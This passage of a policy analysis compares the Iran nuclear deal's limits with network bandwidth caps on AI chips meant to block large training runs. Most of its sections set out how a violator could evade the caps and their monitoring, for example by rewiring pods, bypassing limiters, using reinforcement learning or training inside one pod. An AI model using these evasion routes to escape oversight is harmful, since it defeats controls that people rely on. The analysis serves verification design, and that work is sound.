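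The case does show why governments should be wary of basing thresholds on existing products. The 600 GB limit matched the best product then on sale, not the point at which training becomes difficult. Nvidia could also see from the limit exactly how much to change. A treaty that set its cap a little below the capacity of existing networks would probably repeat the mistake, whereas Scher and Thiergart started from the traffic that training needs.

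The Commerce Department dropped the link-speed condition in October 2023. Its new tests used total computing performance and performance per unit of chip area, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls. According to Ansari, an executive order issued the same month still used link speed, requiring reports on computing clusters with networking above 100 Gb/s that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

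### The H20

Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20, which has about a seventh of the H100's computing performance but faster memory. The faster memory suits it to serving, because a chip must read the model's weights from memory to write each new token, and the reading often takes longer than the arithmetic. Training processes many tokens together, so it makes fuller use of a chip's computing performance.

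The H20 is better suited to inference than to training, but it is not inference-only hardware. It kept the H100's full link speed of 900 GB per second, so an owner could connect thousands of H20s and train a large model. Matching an H100 cluster's arithmetic speed would take about seven times as many chips, far short of the hundredfold penalty that Scher and Thiergart wanted. Ansari points out that export controls give no way to stop buyers from combining weaker chips like this.

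American policy on the H20 then changed several times. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence to sell it to China, and Nvidia said the requirement also covered other chips with the same memory or link bandwidth. By August the government had agreed to grant licences in return for a share of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would also consider applications, case by case, for chips as powerful as the H200, an improved H100. Its limits for these applications covered computing performance and memory bandwidth but not link bandwidth, so a licensed buyer could still link the chips into a training cluster.

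## Which nuclear design limits carry over to capped hardware?

Most of the nuclear limits have a workable counterpart in capped hardware. Monitoring new production carries over best. A low limit on the number of machines carries over worst, because companies need many chips to serve AI models to the public. A fleet of that size becomes dangerous if it loses its caps. 4,400 capped pods would take almost nine years to train a model ten times the size of the ones they serve, but they might take nine days without the caps.

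Only a few of these comparisons appear in published work. Ansari compares a register of AI chips to states' accounts of nuclear material, and Scher and Thiergart cite the Iran deal when discussing how easily a government could abandon a cap. The other pairings in the table, and all the ratings, are inferences from how the limits work.

| Nuclear limit | Counterpart for AI | Carries over? | Main reason |
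|---|---|---|---|
| Lower enrichment, with denser fuel to compensate | Slower links between pods, with pods large enough to hold a model | On a condition | Serving must go on needing far less traffic than training |
| Fixed cascade piping | Fixed network layout | Partly | A cap slows misuse far more than the piping did, but may be quicker to undo |
| Limit on centrifuge numbers | Limit on chip numbers | Partly | Inspectors can count chips, but serving needs a large fleet |
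| Surplus centrifuges in monitored storage | Fast network equipment in monitored storage | On a condition | Replacements must be hard to buy |
| Monitoring of rotor production | Monitoring of chip production | Fully, for new chips | Few factories can make advanced chips |
| Paid conversion and technical help | Help with adapting to caps | Fully | Operators again bear costs that mostly benefit others |

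### Enrichment, piping and machine numbers

Research reactors could give up highly enriched uranium because denser fuel put enough uranium-235 into the same core. A capped data centre similarly has to compensate for slower links between pods, by fitting a whole model in each pod and keeping the links inside it fast. Fuel developers had to prove a new fuel before operators would convert, and engineers would likewise have to show that commercial serving still works under a cap.

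The exchange is less stable for AI. The critical mass of uranium enriched to 20 percent is the same now as when Hafstad proposed the limit in 1954, but the amount of traffic between pods that training needs has been falling. The models people want to use may also become too large for the pods, and enlarging a pod lets its owner train a larger model inside it.

Improving equipment for a permitted use can also make it better for the forbidden one. Engineers developed a dense fuel so that research reactors could switch from highly enriched to low-enriched uranium, but the FRM II reactor in Germany uses that type of fuel with highly enriched uranium. Similarly, pods built to serve very large models would make an excellent training cluster if someone restored the fast links between them.

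Fixed piping constrained Iran less than a network cap would constrain a violator. Iran could have fed a cascade's product through again without changing the piping. Wood and colleagues estimate that a plant used this way makes a little under half as much weapon-grade uranium as one with some of its cascades repiped. Under Lucid Computing's design, a violator who left the network cap in place would train at less than 1/300 of normal speed.

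Both limits fail if someone adds a connection that inspectors miss. JINSA, an American think tank, noted in its analysis of the framework for the Iran deal that inspectors would have to verify the "removal and continued absence" of tubes between the cascades at Natanz. Inspectors of pods would have to do the same for cables, and also look for radio links.

A limit on the number of machines is harder to transfer. Iran could accept a limit of 5,060 centrifuges because Russia supplied the fuel for its only power station, so it had little civilian need for more. An AI company needs chips roughly in proportion to its customers' use, and a limit low enough to protect against breakout would restrict the inference that the agreement is meant to allow. Governments could still set a higher limit to stop the fleet from growing. They should set it in computing power rather than chips because newer machines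 do more, which is the same reason Heinonen and Henderson wanted Iran's limit set in separative work.

### Storage, supply and help for operators

Iran moved its surplus centrifuges into monitored storage. Iran Watch reports that about 2,000 of them were moved from Fordow to Natanz, so Iran would have had to bring them back to use them at Fordow again. Storing them was worthwhile because centrifuges are hard to replace. Network equipment is easier to buy, so a data centre that handed over its fast switches could order more.

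The Arak terms dealt with this problem by combining storage with a ban on replacements. Under the EEAS annex, Iran had to keep its natural-uranium fuel for the original reactor under continuous monitoring until the new one was running, and could not make more. An AI agreement could similarly require suppliers to report large orders of fast switches and cables. Reconnecting 4,400 pods of 72 chips, at one fast link per chip, would take about 317,000 links, which would be hard to buy without being noticed.

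Unused chips are a closer match for surplus centrifuges, because they are the scarce part. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation*, part of a draft treaty to restrict the development of superintelligence, would gather chips in declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor their use or verify that they were switched off. The commentary notes that this would also make the chips easier to destroy if a country persistently violated the treaty. The Iranian case suggests destroying some of them at the outset, because Iran's stored IR-2m centrifuges had no role in the permitted plant but could have sped up a breakout.

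Production monitoring carries over more easily. Ansari describes a register that would give each advanced chip an identifier and track it from the factory to its destruction. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips of the more advanced generations, which the industry labels as below 14 nanometres. Ansari says governments could restrict the lithography machines that print these chips much as they restrict enrichment technology, though he calls the parallel imperfect.

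A register only works if it starts with a complete count. After the IAEA could no longer monitor rotor production in 2021, it could not work out how many centrifuges Iran had made. Companies have likewise been buying AI chips for years without a register. Scher and Thiergart propose to begin with owners' declarations and physical inspections, then keep the known chips under observation. This would leave undeclared chips out of the register.

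Help for operators carries over to capped hardware with few changes. The United States paid for new reactor fuels because conversion mostly benefited people other than the reactors' operators, and operators of capped data centres would be in the same position. Under the Iran deal, according to the EEAS annex, Iran's partners would help it make, test and license fuel for later loads of the redesigned Arak core.

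The equipment for a cap is cheap, so funding for AI operators would help most if it went towards adapting software. Lucid Computing expects its design to cause little trouble for text generation, classification and ranking search results, particularly where companies already use standard serving programs. Research that changes a model's inner workings would be much harder to move to capped hardware. Governments could pay for the software work, and countries that make advanced chips could refuse to sell them to operators who rejected the caps. Such pressure would not work on a government that can supply its own data centres with chips.

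### A breakout time for AI

In 2015 negotiators chose a breakout time of one year and worked back to the number of centrifuges. A proposal published online in September 2026 applies the same method to a pause in AI development. It would set the limits so that a skilled and well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from the permitted models to dangerous ones. The author counts a model as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. The margin is wide because the estimate is uncertain, and governments should still have a year if it turns out to be badly wrong.

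Breakout time is attractive because it lets negotiators trade one limit against another. The proposal suggests that a pause allowing a stronger model and a given number of chips might be about as safe as one allowing a weaker model and twice as many chips. The author would also tighten the limits if someone leaked a better training method, even if this meant destroying the most capable models.

But nobody can calculate this breakout time the way analysts calculated Iran's. AI has no equivalent of the separative work unit to measure how far a permitted model is from a dangerous one, and the permitted models would themselves speed up the research.

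Each pound of uranium takes the same amount of work to enrich, which the author thinks makes uranium different from AI. But most of the work of making weapon-grade uranium is done by the time the material reaches reactor grade. Negotiators therefore limited the stock of reactor-grade uranium, and the proposal to destroy capable models follows similar logic.

A narrower measure suits capped hardware better: how long would the owner need to finish one particular training run? Lucid Computing's reference run uses 40 trillion tokens and about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Without caps, 440 pods, or about 32,000 chips, would finish it in three months:

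440 pods × 0.25 years = 110 pod-years

The caps make the run take at least 350 times as long:

0.25 years × 350 = 87.5 years

If the owner instead removes the caps from ten times as many pods, and they work together perfectly, the time is:

110 pod-years / 4,400 pods = 0.025 years, or about 9 days

The table extends this arithmetic to a smaller fleet.

| Pods | Chips | Time with caps | Time after removing caps |
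|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 7,900 | 350 years | 1 year |
| 440 | 32,000 | 87 years | 3 months |
| 4,400 | 317,000 | 9 years | 9 days |

Once an owner is willing to remove the caps, the 350-fold penalty no longer matters. The warning time then depends on how long the rewiring takes, how many pods the owner can rewire and how quickly others notice. To match the one-year target of the Iran deal without relying on slow rewiring, the whole fleet could have no more than about 110 pods. The single data centre in Cankaya's example has 200,000 chips, 25 times as many as those 110 pods would contain.

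The nine-day estimate is optimistic for the violator. At Lucid Computing's normal speed, 4,400 pods would process about 53 million tokens a second. A five-second training step would therefore use about 260 million tokens, about 16 times as many as a step in Meta's Llama run. Beyond a certain size, larger steps teach a model less per token, so the run would need more data or leave chips idle. At a third of the ideal speed, the run would take about four weeks.

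Ansari lists model expansion, in which a developer trains a smaller model and then adds weights to it, as a loophole in training limits. An existing model could therefore give a violator a head start, as a stock of low-enriched uranium would have given Iran. Refining the new model after the main run would add some time, but Lucid Computing does not claim that its caps would prevent this refinement inside a single pod.

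### Noticing in time

Neither Lucid Computing nor Scher and Thiergart estimate how long it would take to rewire thousands of pods. If inspectors noticed the work five days after it began, the time they took to find the new connections at Fordow in 2023, other governments would have four days to act, plus the time spent on rewiring. Rewiring might add a few hours if the owner only had to flip switches, or several weeks if workers had to fetch equipment from storage and install it.

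An owner could try to avoid notice by rewiring fewer pods. Uncapping 440 of 4,400 pods would stretch the run to three months but leave nine tenths of the fleet untouched. Inspectors who opened 22 pods at random would have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one rewired pod, and they could repeat the inspection several times before the run finished. The very fast breakout would leave them less time, but it would be easier to see because more pods would be rewired.

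The time available would shrink as the fleet grew. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. The country in front stays safe if it can detect a secret advance and restart its own programme before its rival catches up:

time to detect + time to restart < time to catch up

A rival that cheats when the pause begins needs 12 months to catch up. After a year in which both countries comply, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because both have kept adding chips. A rule that inspectors must detect violations within a year would therefore become too lenient as the pause continued. If the rival cheated at the end of the first year and inspectors found out ten months later, it would already have caught up.

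Gan describes these numbers as a scenario rather than an estimate, and assumes that computing power doubles every six months. If a capped fleet grew at that rate, the nine days in the example would fall to just over two days within a year. An agreement that defined an acceptable breakout time would therefore have to limit the fleet's growth or speed up detection every year. The Iran deal avoided this problem in its first ten years by fixing the number and type of operating centrifuges.

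Gan's model also separates discouraging a violation from stopping one. With the payoffs in Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to cancel the expected gain from cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. That may be tolerable if cheating would gain the country only a temporary lead. If one successful run could cause a catastrophe, governments would want a much higher chance of detecting it in time, and in Gan's model they would have to pay for more monitoring.

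Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that inspectors have to detect a forbidden training run before it ends. If they discover it after the owner has trained and copied the model, they have "information, not a warning". Daley therefore wants data centres to report on their activity during training, with a fast procedure for challenging anything suspicious.

### Switches or permanent caps

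Scher and Thiergart warn that a government could easily abandon their switchable cap, as the United States abandoned the Iran deal. But they also see advantages in making the cap switchable. Governments could adjust the cap as training methods improved, and remove it if large training runs became safe. A country might also join an agreement more readily if it knew it could leave.

A switch can also help the country that complies with the agreement. In Gan's model, that country responds to cheating by restarting its own development, which it can do quickly if its caps come off quickly. If two countries had equal fleets and one noticed the other's violation after five days, it would finish the same run about five days after the cheater. Such a short lead makes cheating less worthwhile. But the response also restarts the race that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

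The Iran deal required both reversible and irreversible changes. Iran could reinstall its stored centrifuges, but it could not reuse the Arak reactor's old vessel after filling it with concrete. Making that change permanent was reasonable because the permitted reactor would never need the old vessel. Fast links between pods, however, may be needed again if governments later want to approve a large training run. Governments could still make restoring the links slower by having the equipment removed instead of switched off.

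Existing treaties give little guidance on when to reverse a limit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys arms and environmental agreements and finds none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly cover how a member may leave. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading AI data centre. This would let members respond if a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to rival them.

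Four months' notice of withdrawal would achieve little if a government could remove the limits on its hardware the same day. Storing the fast network equipment abroad until the notice period ended would bring the time needed to remove those limits closer to four months. The withdrawing government could still buy replacements, so the supply of that equipment would also need controls.

Caps built into chips would be harder to remove, but they would arrive late. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and a further four years to install enough of the new chips. If work began in early 2027, it would finish between mid-2032 and 2035. Enforcing the caps depends on chip manufacturing being concentrated, and Ansari thinks that concentration could erode by about 2032, or by 2036 on more hopeful assumptions. By contrast, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025)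 predicts that a serious effort could make checks on data centres possible within a few years, using devices installed alongside the chips.

Built-in caps would not be fully permanent either. Scher and Thiergart point out that over decades, a determined country could make its own chips without them. Old chips would be a more immediate problem. Just 440 uncapped pods would be enough to complete the reference run in three months, no matter how many other pods were capped. Replacing a fleet with capped chips would leave a large surplus of uncapped ones, which somebody would have to destroy or guard.

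A fixed cap in a chip would also be hard to correct. The right level depends on the size of current models and the efficiency of training, and both change faster than chips wear out. Manufacturers could make the cap adjustable through signed software updates, as in Petrie and colleagues' secure-processor design, but then the agreement would have to settle who could sign them.

Whether hardware should enforce the rules automatically depends on how much damage a short violation could do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements that chips enforce automatically with agreements in which chips only help each side verify the other's conduct. According to the paper, verification would generally be more stable, provided it addresses the underlying risk, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead. Automatic enforcement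 could be better if a brief, large-scale violation could cause a catastrophe or give the violator a decisive advantage before others responded. A nine-day breakout might be such a case, which strengthens the argument for building caps into later chips even if the first caps are in network equipment.

### Evidence of tampering

Any of these devices would sit in a building controlled by the party it restrains. Tamper-proof hardware is supposed to withstand an attack by its owner, while tamper-evident hardware only has to show afterwards that an attack took place. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for states, and takes the IAEA as the model. A government can open a container that has an IAEA seal on it, but the inspectors will find out.

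Ansari's argument depends on what different attackers can do. A company trying to avoid a rule would mostly look for weaknesses in software, and existing protections such as signed firmware can address many of these. A well-funded criminal or militant group might measure a chip's power use to extract its secret keys, or disturb its voltage to make a check fail. Against both, the protection only has to make cheating cost more than complying.

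A state could go further and rewire the circuits inside a chip with a focused beam of ions. A specialised laboratory with unlimited access to one chip could probably defeat any affordable protection. But it would have to repeat the work on thousands of chips, which Ansari considers economically implausible even for a state. Inspectors could also look for signs of tampering by cutting open a sample of chips or checking for gaps in the register.

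This argument is stronger for caps inside chips than for caps at the edge of a pod. To uncap the reference run's hardware, an attacker would have to alter about 32,000 chips if the caps were inside the chips, but bypass only 440 devices if they were at the pod's edge. Bypassing a device might take only an extra cable. For pod caps, the seals and cameras therefore have to cover the cables, server cases and empty sockets as well as the device that limits the traffic.

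Inspectors also have to learn quickly when a seal is broken. If they checked every month, they could arrive after a nine-day run had finished. The damage to the IAEA's cameras at Karaj was evident, but inspectors saw it only months later. A device at the edge of a pod could send a signed message every few minutes to confirm that its seals were intact, and the agreement could treat a missing message as an alarm. Petrie and colleagues' enclosure, which disables the chip when someone opens it, would also delay the owner, who would have to find new chips.

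Evidence of tampering gives little protection against a device compromised before it arrived. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states, since a backdoor added during design or manufacture could affect a whole production run without breaking a seal. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list comparing a scanned chip with its published design among the unsolved research problems. They see an advantage in separate devices, which both sides could vet and engineers could design for security from the start. Lucid Computing's suggestion of two limiters in series, one made by each side, would help for the same reason.

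Governments would also have to agree on how to treat a broken seal. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an AI agreement could make the refusal itself a breach. The same rule could apply to an unexplained broken seal or missing signal. It would have to allow for accidents, because in a fleet of thousands of pods some sensors will fail and some technicians will make mistakes.

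How much doubt to accept is a political choice. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a calculation by seismologists, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. For AI, Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on graduated penalties, from extra inspections to the loss of market access. They would have little time to negotiate these terms after a breach, since there may be only about nine days between the first cut cable and a finished model.

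## Where does the nuclear comparison fail?

The nuclear comparison fails most seriously when the permitted use is dangerous in itself. Reactor fuel needs months of further work before it can become a bomb, but a capable AI model can do harm as soon as someone runs it, and a bandwidth cap does not prevent that. Another serious problem is that training a model of a given ability takes less computing every year, so a fixed cap could become ineffective within two to five years. Developers also now improve models largely by running them and learning from the results, so permitted inference contributes to training. Three other differences are less serious: people can copy a model without leaving a trace, owners can train smaller models inside a single pod, and companies have already installed millions of chips. This ranking is an inference from the evidence, not a published finding.

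### When serving is itself dangerous

A model that can help someone make a biological weapon does so during inference, which the caps do not restrict. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a developer trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to watch even small clusters, which Barnett thinks could be prohibitively difficult. Caps would not help because, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out, a network limit cannot show which of two models a pod is running.

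The closest nuclear parallel is a research reactor that runs on highly enriched uranium, because the fuel for the permitted work is already bomb material. Converting these reactors to a different fuel solved that problem, and many lost little performance. A government could similarly make operators replace a dangerous model with a weaker one, but customers would lose the abilities they were paying for.

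Serving can also speed up AI research. *AI software progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, includes a study of the people who write OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. They added code that would normally take very high effort on about 2 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 percent a year later. This suggests AI is helping them, though it doesn't show how much faster new models arrive as a result.

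Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. For that to happen, AI systems would have to take over research tasks quickly enough, and their research output per unit of computing would have to grow quickly enough. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return on research effort, where a value above 1 means doubling the effort more than doubles the result. Based on recent trends, the central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for research output per unit of computing. Both values were above 1 in 49 percent of the simulations, though Tadepalli says this is not the probability of runaway progress.

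Tadepalli's model counts only the computing used for inference, which capped pods would still provide. It leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments and training, which a cap would restrict. Automated researchers might therefore have many ideas but few chances to try them on large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if training runs keep growing, so progress on fixed computing eventually stops. But it also suggests that researchers might learn to make better use of small training runs. A cap could slow automated research while steering it towards methods that work inside a pod.

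The best reply is to introduce the caps before anyone trains a dangerous model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It would let people keep using existing models but would stop development before AI can automate AI research. If governments acted later, they would also need to control inference, for example by allowing pods to load only approved models.

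This reply depends on timing, and Barnett warns that governments will get no reliable signal that they are about to be too late. The amount of AI labour that permitted chips can supply is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Falling computing needs

Making a bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium takes between 5,000 and 6,000 separative work units (SWU), a figure fixed by physics. The computing needed to train a model of a given ability, however, falls as developers improve their methods and data.

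Estimates of the rate differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a fall of roughly two- to sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looks at how quickly developers can match an ability that an earlier model reached, and finds a fall of 16- to 60-fold a year. MIRI favours halting the development of more capable AI, and both Barnett and Scher work there.

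Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews many such estimates. Its best guess, from February 2026, is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50 times a year. This is probably the most useful single estimate, because it covers every stage of training and draws on several methods. The range is wide partly because developers rarely disclose how much computing they used.

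Falling computing needs would therefore eventually cancel the effect of a cap that slows training 100-fold, and the table shows how long this would take. At that point, a violator using capped hardware could train a model of the original ability as quickly as an owner of uncapped hardware could have at the start.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | 100-fold slowdown lasts | 350-fold slowdown lasts |
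|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 8.5 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 5.3 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 2.5 years |
| 50-fold | 1.2 years | 1.5 years |

Lucid Computing's reference run would take 87 years on 440 capped pods. If the computing needed to train an equally capable model fell tenfold a year and the caps never changed, a run begun one year later would take about 9 years. A run begun after two years would take about 10 months, and one begun after three years would take about a month. These figures assume that the caps would still slow each run 350-fold. If the computing needs fell because the model was smaller, the caps would slow the run less and would fail sooner.

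The caps might slow this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the improvement between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both save more computing in larger runs. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computing than an older design in the small runs that Epoch AI cites, and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. If an agreement stopped training runs from growing, these savings would stop growing too.

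However, this evidence is extrapolated from small experiments by a factor of about 100,000. Epoch AI also notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training computing, probably because developers had better data. A government should not assume that caps would stop progress.

Governments could instead revise the caps regularly. Improvements in Iran's centrifuges are a partial precedent for this problem. By Strategic Simplicity's figures, the machines have improved by roughly 20 percent a year since 2015, but a limit set in separative work units (SWU) would have remained effective. Better centrifuges do the same work faster, much as better chips do, but they don't reduce the amount of work needed for a bomb. A more efficient bomb design could, but Kuperman's estimate for Iran implied a one-time reduction of about half.

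Negotiators can also lower a cap only so far, because it must leave room for serving. Both proposed caps are already no more than twice the expected traffic, so negotiators could not cut either one tenfold every year. They would soon have to reduce the number of chips or the size of pods instead, either of which would affect customers.

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as training. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and allow governments to revise both thresholds. It would also prohibit work on better general training methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so inspectors could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that permitted training used only approved methods.

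The Iran deal restricted centrifuge research too, but it covered one country and a few types of machine. A ban on AI research would have to cover ideas that a small team could develop almost anywhere. Barnett thinks a pause would need some research restrictions to last more than a few months, but expects them to work far less well once AI systems can do the research.

### How serving feeds training

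Nuclear negotiators also had to deal with permitted work that contributes to a bomb, so the Iran deal controlled the Arak reactor's spent fuel and the stock of low-enriched uranium.

Inference contributes to training mainly through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model uses inference to attempt many tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely.

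In June 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis still described spending on reinforcement learning as small compared with pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from existing text. That is no longer always true. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives figures for a model with 501 billion weights from the company Reflection. Pretraining used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, while reinforcement learning used about 10,500 chips for four weeks, or about 2.2 times as much chip time. Between 80 and 84 percent of the reinforcement learning chips were running the model, so inference accounted for more than half the chip time across the two stages.

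Other developers report lower shares. In a smaller test, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) found that generating attempts took 49 to 58 percent of the time. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a model for Indian languages, records only 763 chip-hours of reinforcement learning out of about 53,000. Beam's higher share is possible at large scale, but not every developer reaches it.

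A violator could have many pods generate attempts while one pod updated the weights. The attempts are mostly text, so they would fit easily under a cap. The updated weights are much larger, and every pod generating attempts needs them regularly. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a model with 397 billion weights that learned to operate a computer. The model went through 1,000 updates in about five days, and the copies generating attempts could lag by at most four updates, or about half an hour.

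The table shows how long it would take to send one update to a pod. The second row shows the time if the developer trains only a small set of added weights, 1 percent of the total.

| What the pod receives | At 1 Mb/s | At 1 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights (794 GB) | 74 days | 1.8 hours |
| Added weights only (8 GB) | 18 hours | 1 minute |

At 1 Mb/s, sending all the weights would take far too long, and sending only the added ones would still stretch the five-day run to about six months. At 1 Gb/s, sending all the weights would make the run take about four times as long. Sending only the added weights would barely slow it, though Lucid Computing's random router would make them harder to deliver. The pod doing the updates would also be a bottleneck, because Qwen-CUA used 256 chips for that job and a 128-chip pod would need at least twice as long. These estimates support the tighter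 cap, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that both reinforcement learning and training with added weights might get around a limit.

Served models also produce training material. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes how current models help people prepare training tasks for later models. A violator could also use a permitted model for distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, the smaller model kept 97 percent of the original's abilities and took about 3 percent of the computing to train.

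This material would be hard to limit the way the Iran deal limited low-enriched uranium. In one test, Beam generated at least 457 tokens a second per chip. At that rate, 440 pods could generate 23.8 trillion tokens, as many as Beam's entire pretraining set, in 19 days. The text would fit on a few large hard drives. An inspector could count the data leaving each pod, but training material looks like answers to customers, and a limit on total output would also restrict the service to customers.

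Even with a perfect count of generated tokens, negotiators would not know where to set the limit. In the Iran negotiations, they could calculate how much enrichment work the permitted uranium stock represented. But nobody can say how much training a trillion tokens of generated text would save, because that depends on what the text contains and how the developer uses it.

Generated text cannot produce a new model until somebody trains on it, just as low-enriched uranium cannot become a bomb until somebody enriches it further. An agreement could therefore control the training rather than the text. This would work better for pretraining, which needs heavy communication between pods, than for reinforcement learning, where most of the computation is inference.

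### Copies and missing traces

Copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so there is no shortfall for inspectors to find. Enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium, so inspectors can detect missing material by comparing what went into a plant with what came out. Enrichment also leaves particles, like those inspectors found at Fordow.

Copies of a model's weights are also small and numerous. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training produces many copies because developers spread the model over many chips and save it repeatedly. Even if tamper-proof records covered the whole training run, someone might extract the weights by measuring the hardware's physical behaviour, and the developer would have the easiest access to that hardware. Barnett calls verifying that weights have been deleted an unsolved problem.

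A successful violation is much harder to undo with AI models than with enriched uranium. Under the 2015 deal, Iran could show inspectors that it had disposed of its uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent. A government that had trained a forbidden model could restore the caps on its hardware and invite inspectors back, but it could not prove that it had destroyed every copy of the model. Other governments would therefore need to stop the training run before it finished.

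Uranium can be hard to trace too. The IAEA still cannot locate Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent, although inspectors know that it must still exist somewhere because matter is conserved.

The best reply is to count chips instead of models, since chips are physical objects that owners cannot copy. A large training run also needs thousands of them in one place, along with power and cables. Caps on outgoing bandwidth can also help protect weights from thieves. Sending one terabyte out of a pod would take 93 days at 1 Mb/s, though only a little over two hours at 1 Gb/s. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Anthropic already limits outgoing bandwidth for this reason. But a cap does not protect against the operator, who loaded the model and may have kept another copy.

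### Training inside one pod

Under a bandwidth cap, an owner can still train anything that fits inside one pod, which usually includes adapting an existing model. The Indian-language model's 53,000 chip-hours would take 17 days on a 128-chip pod, not counting experiments and failed runs. Qwen-CUA's reinforcement learning used about 61,000 chip-hours, which would take 20 days on the same size of pod if the whole job could fit. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to be so, and one pod might be enough for that.

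Training from scratch takes longer. DeepSeek's two-month V3 run on 2,048 chips would take 32 months on a 128-chip pod. If computing needs have fallen tenfold a year since the model's release in December 2024, the same pod could now train an equally capable model in about ten days. One pod is still far too small to train today's leading models, but a pod of fixed size becomes more useful to a violator every year.

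Small runs are also useful as experiments. Epoch AI finds that final training runs use only a small share of research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Many of the other runs might fit in a pod, so a violator could do much of the preparatory research there and need uncapped hardware only for the final run.

Nuclear limits, like inference-only hardware, still allow small amounts of the activity they restrict. The redesigned Arak reactor, for example, would have needed about six years to make enough plutonium for a first weapon. AI has no comparable figure, because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model.

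Scher and colleagues respond to this uncertainty with low limits. They would allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips in one place without monitoring, an eighth of the pod that Scher and Thiergart propose. At DeepSeek's pace, a 128-chip pod would take about ten months to reach 10²⁴ operations, the threshold above which Scher and colleagues would ban runs. Under their agreement, inspectors would need to monitor activity inside the pods as well as the traffic between them. Capped pods would still make monitoring easier, since no run could grow much beyond one pod's capacity.

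Smaller pods would also help, but they must be large enough to hold the models customers use. Lucid Computing's pods have 13.5 terabytes of fast memory. At eight bytes per weight, and ignoring the space needed for intermediate results, that is enough to train a model with up to about 1.7 trillion weights, roughly 2.5 times the 671 billion in DeepSeek-R1.

### The number of chips

Limits on AI chips would have to cover far more items than nuclear limits have. The American conversion programme has dealt with 111 research reactors and related facilities in 48 years. There are millions of AI chips worldwide, and the data centre in Cankaya's example alone contains 200,000, more than ten times the number of centrifuges Iran had before the nuclear deal.

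This difference is less serious than it looks. Caps apply to pods, so the data centre Cankaya describes would need about 2,800 devices. Engineers also had to analyse each research reactor separately and sometimes develop a new fuel for it, whereas one type of limiter could work on thousands of identical racks. Barnett adds that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power.

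New chips are easier to control because few factories make them. If computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips installed today will provide about 38 percent of the total after one year and 15 percent after two. An agreement that covered only new chips would soon apply to most of the world's capacity.

Scher and colleagues object that the danger comes from the absolute number of uncapped chips, not their share of the total. Lucid Computing's reference run would take three months on about 32,000 uncapped chips. If inspectors missed just over 3 percent of a million chips, a violator who gathered those chips could complete the run in that time.

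Existing chips would be difficult to find. Smuggled chips may have no formal records, governments may not want inspectors in military data centres, and some might stockpile chips before an agreement begins. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, compulsory reporting, power monitoring, short-notice inspections and whistleblower tips. These methods are familiar, and the IAEA has faced similar difficulties with undeclared nuclear sites. The longer governments wait, the more unregistered chips they will have to find, and according to Barnett, the number in smaller countries is already growing rapidly.
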